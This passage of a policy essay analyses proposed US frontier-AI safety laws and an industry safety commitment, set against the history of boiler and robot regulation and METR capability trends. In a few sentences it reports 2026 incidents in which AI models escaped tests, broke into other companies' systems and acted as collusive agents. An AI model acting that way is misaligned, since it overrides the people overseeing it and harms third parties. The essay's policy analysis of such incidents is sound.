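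The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. The bill would direct the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to track how far AI systems can develop their successors.

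By September the incidents were central to the case for legislation. Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, warned in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". In a letter to the Senate's leaders on 16 September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and others, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, called for a strong response to the summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and to several whistleblowers' accounts.

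The incidents did not quickly lead to votes. The Senate was in recess until 14 September. Three days later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the bills had reached the House floor. Senate negotiators were meanwhile drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

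### The Joint Commitment of 29 September

The White House acted first, with an agreement instead of a law. On 29 September President Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the four-point plan centres on internal controls and independent audits.

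The agreement set no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

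*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agreement has no penalties for missing these dates. The agreement also sets no deadline for auditors to finish. Auditors will start a month before the companies must have standards to audit against, and each company will write its own standards. An auditor could then find that a company had met its standards without being able to say whether they were strict enough.

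Because the dates are set, outsiders can still ask on 1 January 2027 whether a company has hired an auditor and who it is. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire outside auditors a year earlier, from January 2026, and would have placed a legal duty on developers that the auditors could check them against.

The agreement followed the summer's break-ins and came nine days after the near miss that led OpenAI to pause some of its work. The timing suggests that the incidents helped bring it about. But if Bullock is right about April, the White House was already moving towards some kind of oversight because of what Mythos Preview could do.

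### Who would write, test and block

The most demanding federal proposals appeared in early December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft of their SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Trahan had by then revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills for Transformer, an AI policy newsletter that favours strong regulation. Under all three, a regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee how advanced models are evaluated, and the government could block a dangerous model, but the bills differ in who would do most of the evaluation work.

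| Bill | Who sets the safety standard | Who tests the model | How the government can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The government | Government evaluators inside the company | The commerce secretary can stop a release |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, through licensing | Independent verification organisations | The regulator can refuse to license a release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Developers, as there are no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | The government can block a dangerous model |

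An *independent verification organisation* is a private body that checks developers. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, it would need a government licence, and the developer would hire it. The steamboat law of 1838 created a similar conflict of interest by letting owners choose and pay their inspectors, although licensing should keep out the worst organisations. Government evaluators avoid this conflict, but CAISI would need enough skilled people to place inside every large developer, and the companies can pay those people more.

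The SAFE draft also goes furthest in other ways. It would require tests before a company uses a model internally, as well as before it sells the model. A licence that applied only at release would not have covered the unreleased model behind the July intrusion. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities or the inputs to developing them, and let it require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

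Most of these duties would begin 18 months after the draft became law, so even if it passed into law on 1 January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028. The commerce secretary could, though, issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Eight months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of the draft, so the law could be well behind the technology by the time it took effect.

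The delay is needed because somebody has to write the standards. The EU had to postpone its own requirements because its standards were late. The emergency powers would cover part of the gap, but without evaluators inside the companies, the secretary would often have to learn of a danger from the company itself.

### The rules inside the July FRONTIER Act

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the July version of her bill in enough detail to trace how it would apply in an emergency. Trahan has since revised the bill, but the earlier text shows what legislators must decide when they give a government the power to stop a model.

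The bill divides developers into three tiers. Anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model must publish a report when releasing it. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also have a safety framework and a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending must also pay a verification organisation for continuous assessment.

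If this organisation concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. On a preliminary finding, the secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only on fresh evidence. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Penalties are up to $10 million a day for violating an order and up to $1 million a day for other violations. At the maximum rate for other violations, a company with $5 billion in revenue would reach the EU's maximum fine after 150 days.

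The weakest part is the standard that the verification organisations would apply. A developer must reduce risk enough "to ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". Take a model with expected benefits of $10 billion and a chance p of causing a loss of $100 billion. If "outweigh" means that the expected benefits exceed the expected loss, the model passes when

p × $100 billion < $10 billion, so p < 0.1

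On this reading, the verifier could approve a model with a 9 per cent chance of a $100 billion disaster. The British rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" is stricter, because it applies even to a nuclear plant whose benefits outweigh its risks. The FRONTIER test also adds up benefits and losses regardless of who gets them, although the developer collects much of the benefit and strangers suffer most of the loss. A regulator might interpret "outweigh" more strictly, but the text would not require it to.

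The bill also lets the regulator raise the thresholds for coverage, but its summary mentions no power to lower them. Raising them would keep small companies exempt as computing gets cheaper. But if training becomes more efficient, as in the earlier example, developers could train dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the regulator would have to ask Congress to change the law to cover them.

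### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic circulated its own draft AI safety bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that evaluators would need no licence and that the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

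Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it could make preventing the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. That can happen when a law replaces vague existing powers with one narrow procedure. The same concern applies in part to the July FRONTIER Act, whose emergency orders were to be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. However, Anthropic's draft requires the government to win in court before it can stop a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets officials stop the model first and the developer challenge the order afterward. If the danger is imminent, this difference could matter more than any other between the two.

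### The case against binding rules

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the September agreement as a path towards self-regulation but says questions remain. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation. ARI and its co-signatories reply that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They want the government to set binding standards and require independent audits.

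The German website incident supports ARI on one point. OpenAI knew about it for weeks before the public did, so a regulator that relied on companies to volunteer information would have learned of it late. This is strong evidence for compulsory incident reports but weaker evidence for government-written standards, since no one has shown that officials would have written a rule that prevented the break-in.

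Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, raises a more difficult objection in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. He argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". British manufacturers said much the same about boilers in 1817. Freedman was supporting the July FRONTIER Act, but his argument counts against the SAFE draft, in which the government sets the standards. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs answers that the SAFE proposal can adapt as the technology changes. Standards set by an agency are easier to revise than a statute, but the agency would still have to measure a danger that nobody can yet measure.

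The complaint that regulation burdens small companies has less force against these bills than against earlier ones, because a company that has spent $10 billion on AI in three years can afford an audit. Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsors, defended its spending thresholds because they spare start-ups from "unnecessary federal red tape".

State laws have caused a separate dispute that does not follow party lines. The July sponsors wanted a uniform national standard, and their bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. The law firm DLA Piper noted in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the June draft could override all three existing state laws on frontier developers. Bullock considered that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm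 than good because of its sweeping effect on state law. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called overriding the states a "non-starter".

### What the incidents changed

None of the three bills compared in December would override stronger state laws, a change that Hashim and colleagues call remarkable. The summer's incidents are one possible cause. Jacobs objected that AI companies set their own rules even though their models had escaped from tests and hacked other firms, and Beyer also cited recent incidents. But the Democrats also won control of Congress in November, and Obernolte, who had wanted a national standard, is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act. Either change would have made it easier to leave the state laws in place.

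The break-ins had much less influence on the main ideas in the bills. SB 1047 already included outside audits, incident reports, a shutdown requirement and the 10²⁶ compute threshold in 2024, before anything had gone badly wrong. In the United States, then, people specified most of the requirements in advance and used the incidents to argue for adopting them. The incidents probably made it easier to propose government testing and control over unreleased models, but neither had yet become law. The existing state laws predate the July disclosure, and after it the government obtained only promises without penalties.

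Congress may still act before a disaster on the scale these laws define. The SAFE draft is the only one of the three with support from both parties, because it has one Republican sponsor. Its most far-reaching provision limits how fast a developer may increase its models' capabilities. This provision is also the most anticipatory, because no known accident has come from AI systems improving themselves too quickly.

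## What the cases share and where they differ

Rules for boilers and robots, like those proposed for AI, were often written before the incidents that people used to argue for them. The table compares the cases, with waiting times counted from the earliest dated warning or proposal. Choosing that date takes some judgement. The wait for British factory boilers is 85 years if counted from the parliamentary inquiry of 1817, as it is here, but 48 if counted from the Manchester association in 1854.

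| Case | Trigger | Evidence used | Installed base | Author | Enforcer | First warning to binding rule | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French boilers | Explosions abroad | Foreign reports, calculation | About 200 engines | Academy of Sciences | State mining engineers | 4 years (1819–1823) | Loosened 1865, partly restored 1880 |
| British factory boilers | Decades of deaths | Explosion records | Thousands in 1817 | Insurers, then Parliament | Insurers, then the state | 85 years (1817–1902) | – |
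| US steamboats | Explosions, fires | Experiments, casualty lists | Hundreds of boats | Congress | Federal inspectors | 36 years (1816–1852) | Central head added 1871 |
| US factory boilers | Brockton explosion | Inquest | About 100,000 in 1890 | Massachusetts board, then ASME | States | 28 years (1880–1908) | National code 1915 |
| Electric wiring | Early fires | Fires, then laboratory tests | Few lit buildings | Fire insurers | Insurers, then public authorities | Cheaper cover from 1881, legal force later | National code 1897 |
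| Missile safety | Weapons too dangerous for trial and error | Hazard analysis | New systems | US Air Force | Air Force, by contract | 16 years (1946–1962) | All services 1969 |
| Reactor leaks and operator error | Three Mile Island | Fault and event trees | Dozens of plants | NRC | NRC | 5 years or more (from 1974) | More after Chernobyl and Fukushima |
| Robot fences | Near misses, then deaths | Hazard analysis | About 6,200 US robots in 1982 | Trade group | None (voluntary) | 9 years to a standard (1977–1986) | 1992, 1999, 2012, 2025 |
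| Robot contact limits | Plans to remove fences | Pain experiments | No accident record | ISO committee | None (voluntary) | 34 years to a specification (1982–2016) | Joined main standard 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Expected harm | Model of product law | Unknown | EU legislators, standards bodies | National authorities | 6 years or more (2021–2027) | Postponed 2026 |
| AI company frameworks | Expected harm | Tests of models | A few frontier models | The companies | The companies | Not binding | Nine Anthropic versions in under three years |
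| California's SB 53 | Expected harm | Expert report | Probably no model above the threshold in 2024 | State legislature | The state | 2 years (2024–2026) | None yet |

California's AI law was the quickest, but it mainly requires companies to publish their own rules and follow them. The French ordinance is the only law in the table that was both quick and technically demanding.

### Four conditions for an early rule

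An early rule seems more likely if accidents have happened elsewhere, if someone can measure the hazard without seriously hurting anyone, if few machines are in use, and if some party gains from safety. Each condition holds in several of the cases but not in all of them.

France acted on accidents in other countries. Congress had translations of the French ordinances and hundreds of American deaths to consider, yet its steamboat law of 1838 contained almost no technical requirements. The committee that set the contact limits for robots had no foreign accidents with such robots to study. Accidents elsewhere can therefore give a government a reason to act, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient for writing technical requirements.

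Measurement appears to affect how precise a rule is more than whether anyone adopts it. Engineers could test a boiler with cold water or measure the force at which a volunteer felt pain, and both methods produced numbers that an inspector could check. Yet Congress ignored the Franklin Institute's experiments for sixteen years, and legislators included an accuracy requirement in the AI Act that nobody yet knew how to measure.

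The number of machines in use affects enforcement as well as adoption. According to Fressoz, France had one mining engineer check the boilers in each of its 90 or so departments. On average, each engineer had about two steam engines to check when the country had 200, 33 when it had 3,000 in 1838, and almost 280 when it had 25,000 in the 1860s. The engines were not spread evenly, so some engineers had far more, but the averages help explain why the state gave up its yearly visits in 1865.

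Governments can still regulate a technology that has a large installed base. Congress imposed detailed rules on a large steamboat fleet in 1852, and Fressoz reports that Britain regulated steamboat boilers the same year, half a century before it regulated factory boilers. A small installed base does not guarantee regulation either. The United States had few robots in the 1980s, but its robot standard remained voluntary, and in Paris the influential shareholders of a single gasometer shaped the French gas rules.

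Insurers gain from safety, and they paid for much of the work on boilers, wiring and robot contact limits. In Paris, people living near a gasworks or steam engine also had a financial interest, because it lowered the value of their property. *Beck Back in the Nineteenth Century* argues from several controversies of the period, including those over vaccination and the chemical industry, that what people call resistance to progress was crucial in making technologies safer. That may be too strong as a general rule, since the Paris neighbours won better equipment but lost the argument over its location.

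The people with the most to gain from safety requirements often had the least say in them. Fressoz describes a steamboat mechanic who had carried out dangerous manoeuvres on the captain's orders and wanted the right to refuse them. Explosions rose and fell with the economy because owners pushed their boilers harder and put off maintenance when business was good. Workers wanted more authority over the machines, but the French rules gave them less by requiring a valve to be locked.

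A party that gains from safety can still oppose a safety law, as British inspection companies did in 1869 when compulsory inspection threatened their business. Private AI auditors may have a similar reason to prefer a law that requires companies to hire them over one that sends in government evaluators.

### Why successful early rules are hard to find

The twelve cases cannot show how often early rules succeed, because a rule that prevents accidents leaves little trace. Suppose there are 100 hazards and regulators write early rules for 30 of them. Of these rules, 27 work and no serious accident happens, while 3 fail. The other 70 hazards all cause an accident before anyone writes a rule. A historian who starts from accidents will find 73 hazards, of which only 3, or about 4 per cent, had an early rule. The true share is 30 per cent. The historian will also conclude that early rules always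 fail, because every early rule in the sample failed.

The bias can also make early rules look more effective than they were. If 10 of the 27 hazards would never have hurt anyone, the rules for those 10 prevented no injuries, but they have the same injury-free record as the rules for the other 17.

Fressoz mentions a modern example of a rule that few people have heard of, an ISO standard that requires a hole in the top of pen caps so that a child who swallows one can still breathe. A fairer sample would start from proposals instead of accidents. A researcher could take every draft that a standards committee considered in a given decade and trace what happened to each one, including those that nobody adopted.

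### The dispute over evidence

Many people who oppose early AI rules say there is not yet enough evidence of harm. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that industries have long demanded more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print both statements beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress against SB 1047 and invite readers to guess which is which.

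The tobacco case shows that a demand for proof can be a delaying tactic, but not that it is one in the debate over AI. By 1965 doctors could compare the death rates of smokers and non-smokers. Nobody can make a similar comparison for an AI catastrophe, because none has happened.

Casper and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents could be used against them in court. A more recent example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers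 move faster. That may be a good reason, but the removal leaves outsiders unable to check the conclusions.

A good record can also be misleading. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before the disaster of 1986. If the chance of disaster had been 1 in 10 on every flight, the chance of nine safe flights in a row would still have been

0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

Nine successes were therefore weak evidence that the shuttle was safe.

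Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce evidence. They list 15 process measures, including a register of models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had nine fully in place and the United States had one. The Center for AI Policy likewise argues that even if today's safety tests were worthless, that would count only against substantive requirements.

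Process rules such as reports and registers cannot show that a system is safe enough, but they could give a committee the data to set a performance limit later, much as British insurers learned from claims that age made boilers dangerous. Starting with process rules is therefore compatible with the complaint that AI standards regulate process when they should regulate performance.

On the other side, Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe without past data. They also quote an article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 others ask for strong evidence before "highly committal" policy. Five of the 17 had industry ties not disclosed in the article, which is a reason to read it carefully but doesn't make it wrong. A duty to report incidents is hardly a highly committal policy,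 so the two sides may disagree less than their language suggests.

The Internet Governance Project rejects early rules more firmly. It criticises a draft report by California's expert group for suggesting that regulators missed a chance to secure the internet in about 1975. It argues that the internet protocol did not yet exist and that regulators would have been wrong about most of the problems to come. It adds that choices made in ignorance restrict what better-informed people can do later. The project thinks anticipation works three or four years ahead at most, and would rather regulate particular uses, such as flight control, according to how much risk AI adds beyond what society already accepts.

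The 1975 example is a good warning against hindsight. But the French government went from a crude ban to a detailed ordinance in less than two years, and it was regulating machines that already existed, so a horizon of three or four years leaves room for a good deal of early regulation. Doing nothing can also restrict later choices, as it did when people left security out of early networks and later users had to live with that decision.

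Howell, in *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?*, describes a precaution against the wrong hazard. Early rules for cars required a man to walk in front with a red flag, which kept the car to walking pace. Howell argues that regulators were thinking of runaway horses, although a trained driver had more control over a car than over a horse. The rule took away the car's main benefit and gave pedestrians no practice in dealing with fast traffic. AI rules modelled on those for older technologies may have similar effects, and harmonised standards based on product law are an obvious candidate.

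### Collingridge's dilemma

Both sides are responding to a problem that David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, he wrote, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) lists infrastructure, financial obligations and the routines of organisations among the things that can hold a technology in place.

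France escaped the dilemma with boilers because it could learn from explosions that had already happened in Britain. Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out: keeping rules flexible enough to change with new knowledge, and predicting possible futures as early as possible. Both have drawbacks. A company or government that can easily tighten a rule can usually loosen it just as easily, as Anthropic's changes to its policy show. Predictions can also be badly wrong, as the case of the internet in 1975 shows.

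The best reply from those who want early rules is that governments can begin with duties that are easy to reverse. A government can close a register of AI models that proves useless, but a hospital that has reorganised its work around an unsafe system will find it much harder to go back. Those who would rather wait can answer that rules usually outlast their usefulness, as the French thickness formula did, and that a reporting duty may direct a company's attention to the dangers legislators happened to think of first. The case for acting early seems stronger for reports and tests, because a mistake there does little harm. It is weaker for limits on what a model may do, except where the first accident could be too large to learn from.

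### Three differences between AI and machines

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, finds that comparing even very different technologies can be useful, for example by showing that a policy that worked for one would fail for the other. Boilers and robots differ from AI in at least three ways that affect early rules.

AI failures and boiler explosions differ in their possible size and spread. A boiler bursting in one mill did not make the boiler in the next mill more likely to burst, and regulators could learn from thousands of separate explosions. A fault in an AI model is present in every copy, so the first serious failure could affect many users at once. Having identical copies also makes repairs easier. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct every copy in a day, while nobody could thicken the plates of a boiler already in use. The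 developer can't do this for copies that other people have downloaded.

AI products also change within months, whereas a French boiler carried its stamp for years and changed only through wear. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because the model, the software around it and its users' behaviour all change. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind every finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as company governance periodically, carry out extra reviews after a new release or serious incident, and leave the fastest changes to automatic monitoring.

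The remaining difference is that AI testers have no settled measure of danger. Boiler inspectors measured pressure in atmospheres and robot engineers measure force in newtons, and in both cases a higher number fairly directly means greater danger. AI researchers have many measures, but most of them measure what a model can do.

### Five doublings in 18 months

The best-known of these measures is the *time horizon*, which METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people took. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures difficulty, not how long the model works, since models usually finish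 several times faster than people.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for t months, the horizon would grow by a factor of

2^(t/3.6)

Most duties in the SAFE AI Act draft would begin 18 months after it became law, which is five doublings, or a factor of 32. ISO's project on balancing robots is scheduled to take three years, and an AI standard that took as long would span ten doublings, or a factor of 1,024. The typical pressure in American boilers rose from 30 to 80 pounds per square inch between 1850 and 1890, doubling about every 28 years.

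The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. If it were four months instead of 3.6, the factors would be about 23 and 512. The horizons of individual models are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Reanalysing past data cannot show whether the trend will last for three years.

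These factors do not mean that AI will be 32 or 1,000 times as capable, let alone that many times as dangerous. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no scale of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an example in METR's data. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI models than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

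The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can usually check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, though the newest models came close to an acceptable standard. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared estimates based on METR's method with data from inside two companies. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks that OpenAI's models could handle in its own work, and 41 times as long for Google. Company staff may give their models unusually hard tasks,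 but a gap that large is a good reason not to treat the time horizon as a forecast of what AI will do in an ordinary office.

Danger also depends on factors such as what a model can access, who is using it and what safeguards surround it. A model with a long time horizon and no internet connection may be safer than a weaker one that can use a company's bank account. Danger can rise in jumps. A model that can complete only nine steps of a ten-step cyberattack may do little damage, but a small improvement could let it finish. A 32-fold rise in the time horizon could therefore bring a small increase in danger or a very large one.

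The calculation still matters for anyone writing a rule, because the models a committee can test while drafting will be much weaker than those its standard will govern. Measuring the stronger models will also cost more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that if two people each attempt 50 new 32-hour tasks, the human side of the test alone takes 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. After five more doublings, tasks of matching difficulty would last 1,024 hours each, and the same exercise would take 102,400 hours, or about 49 years for one person working full time.
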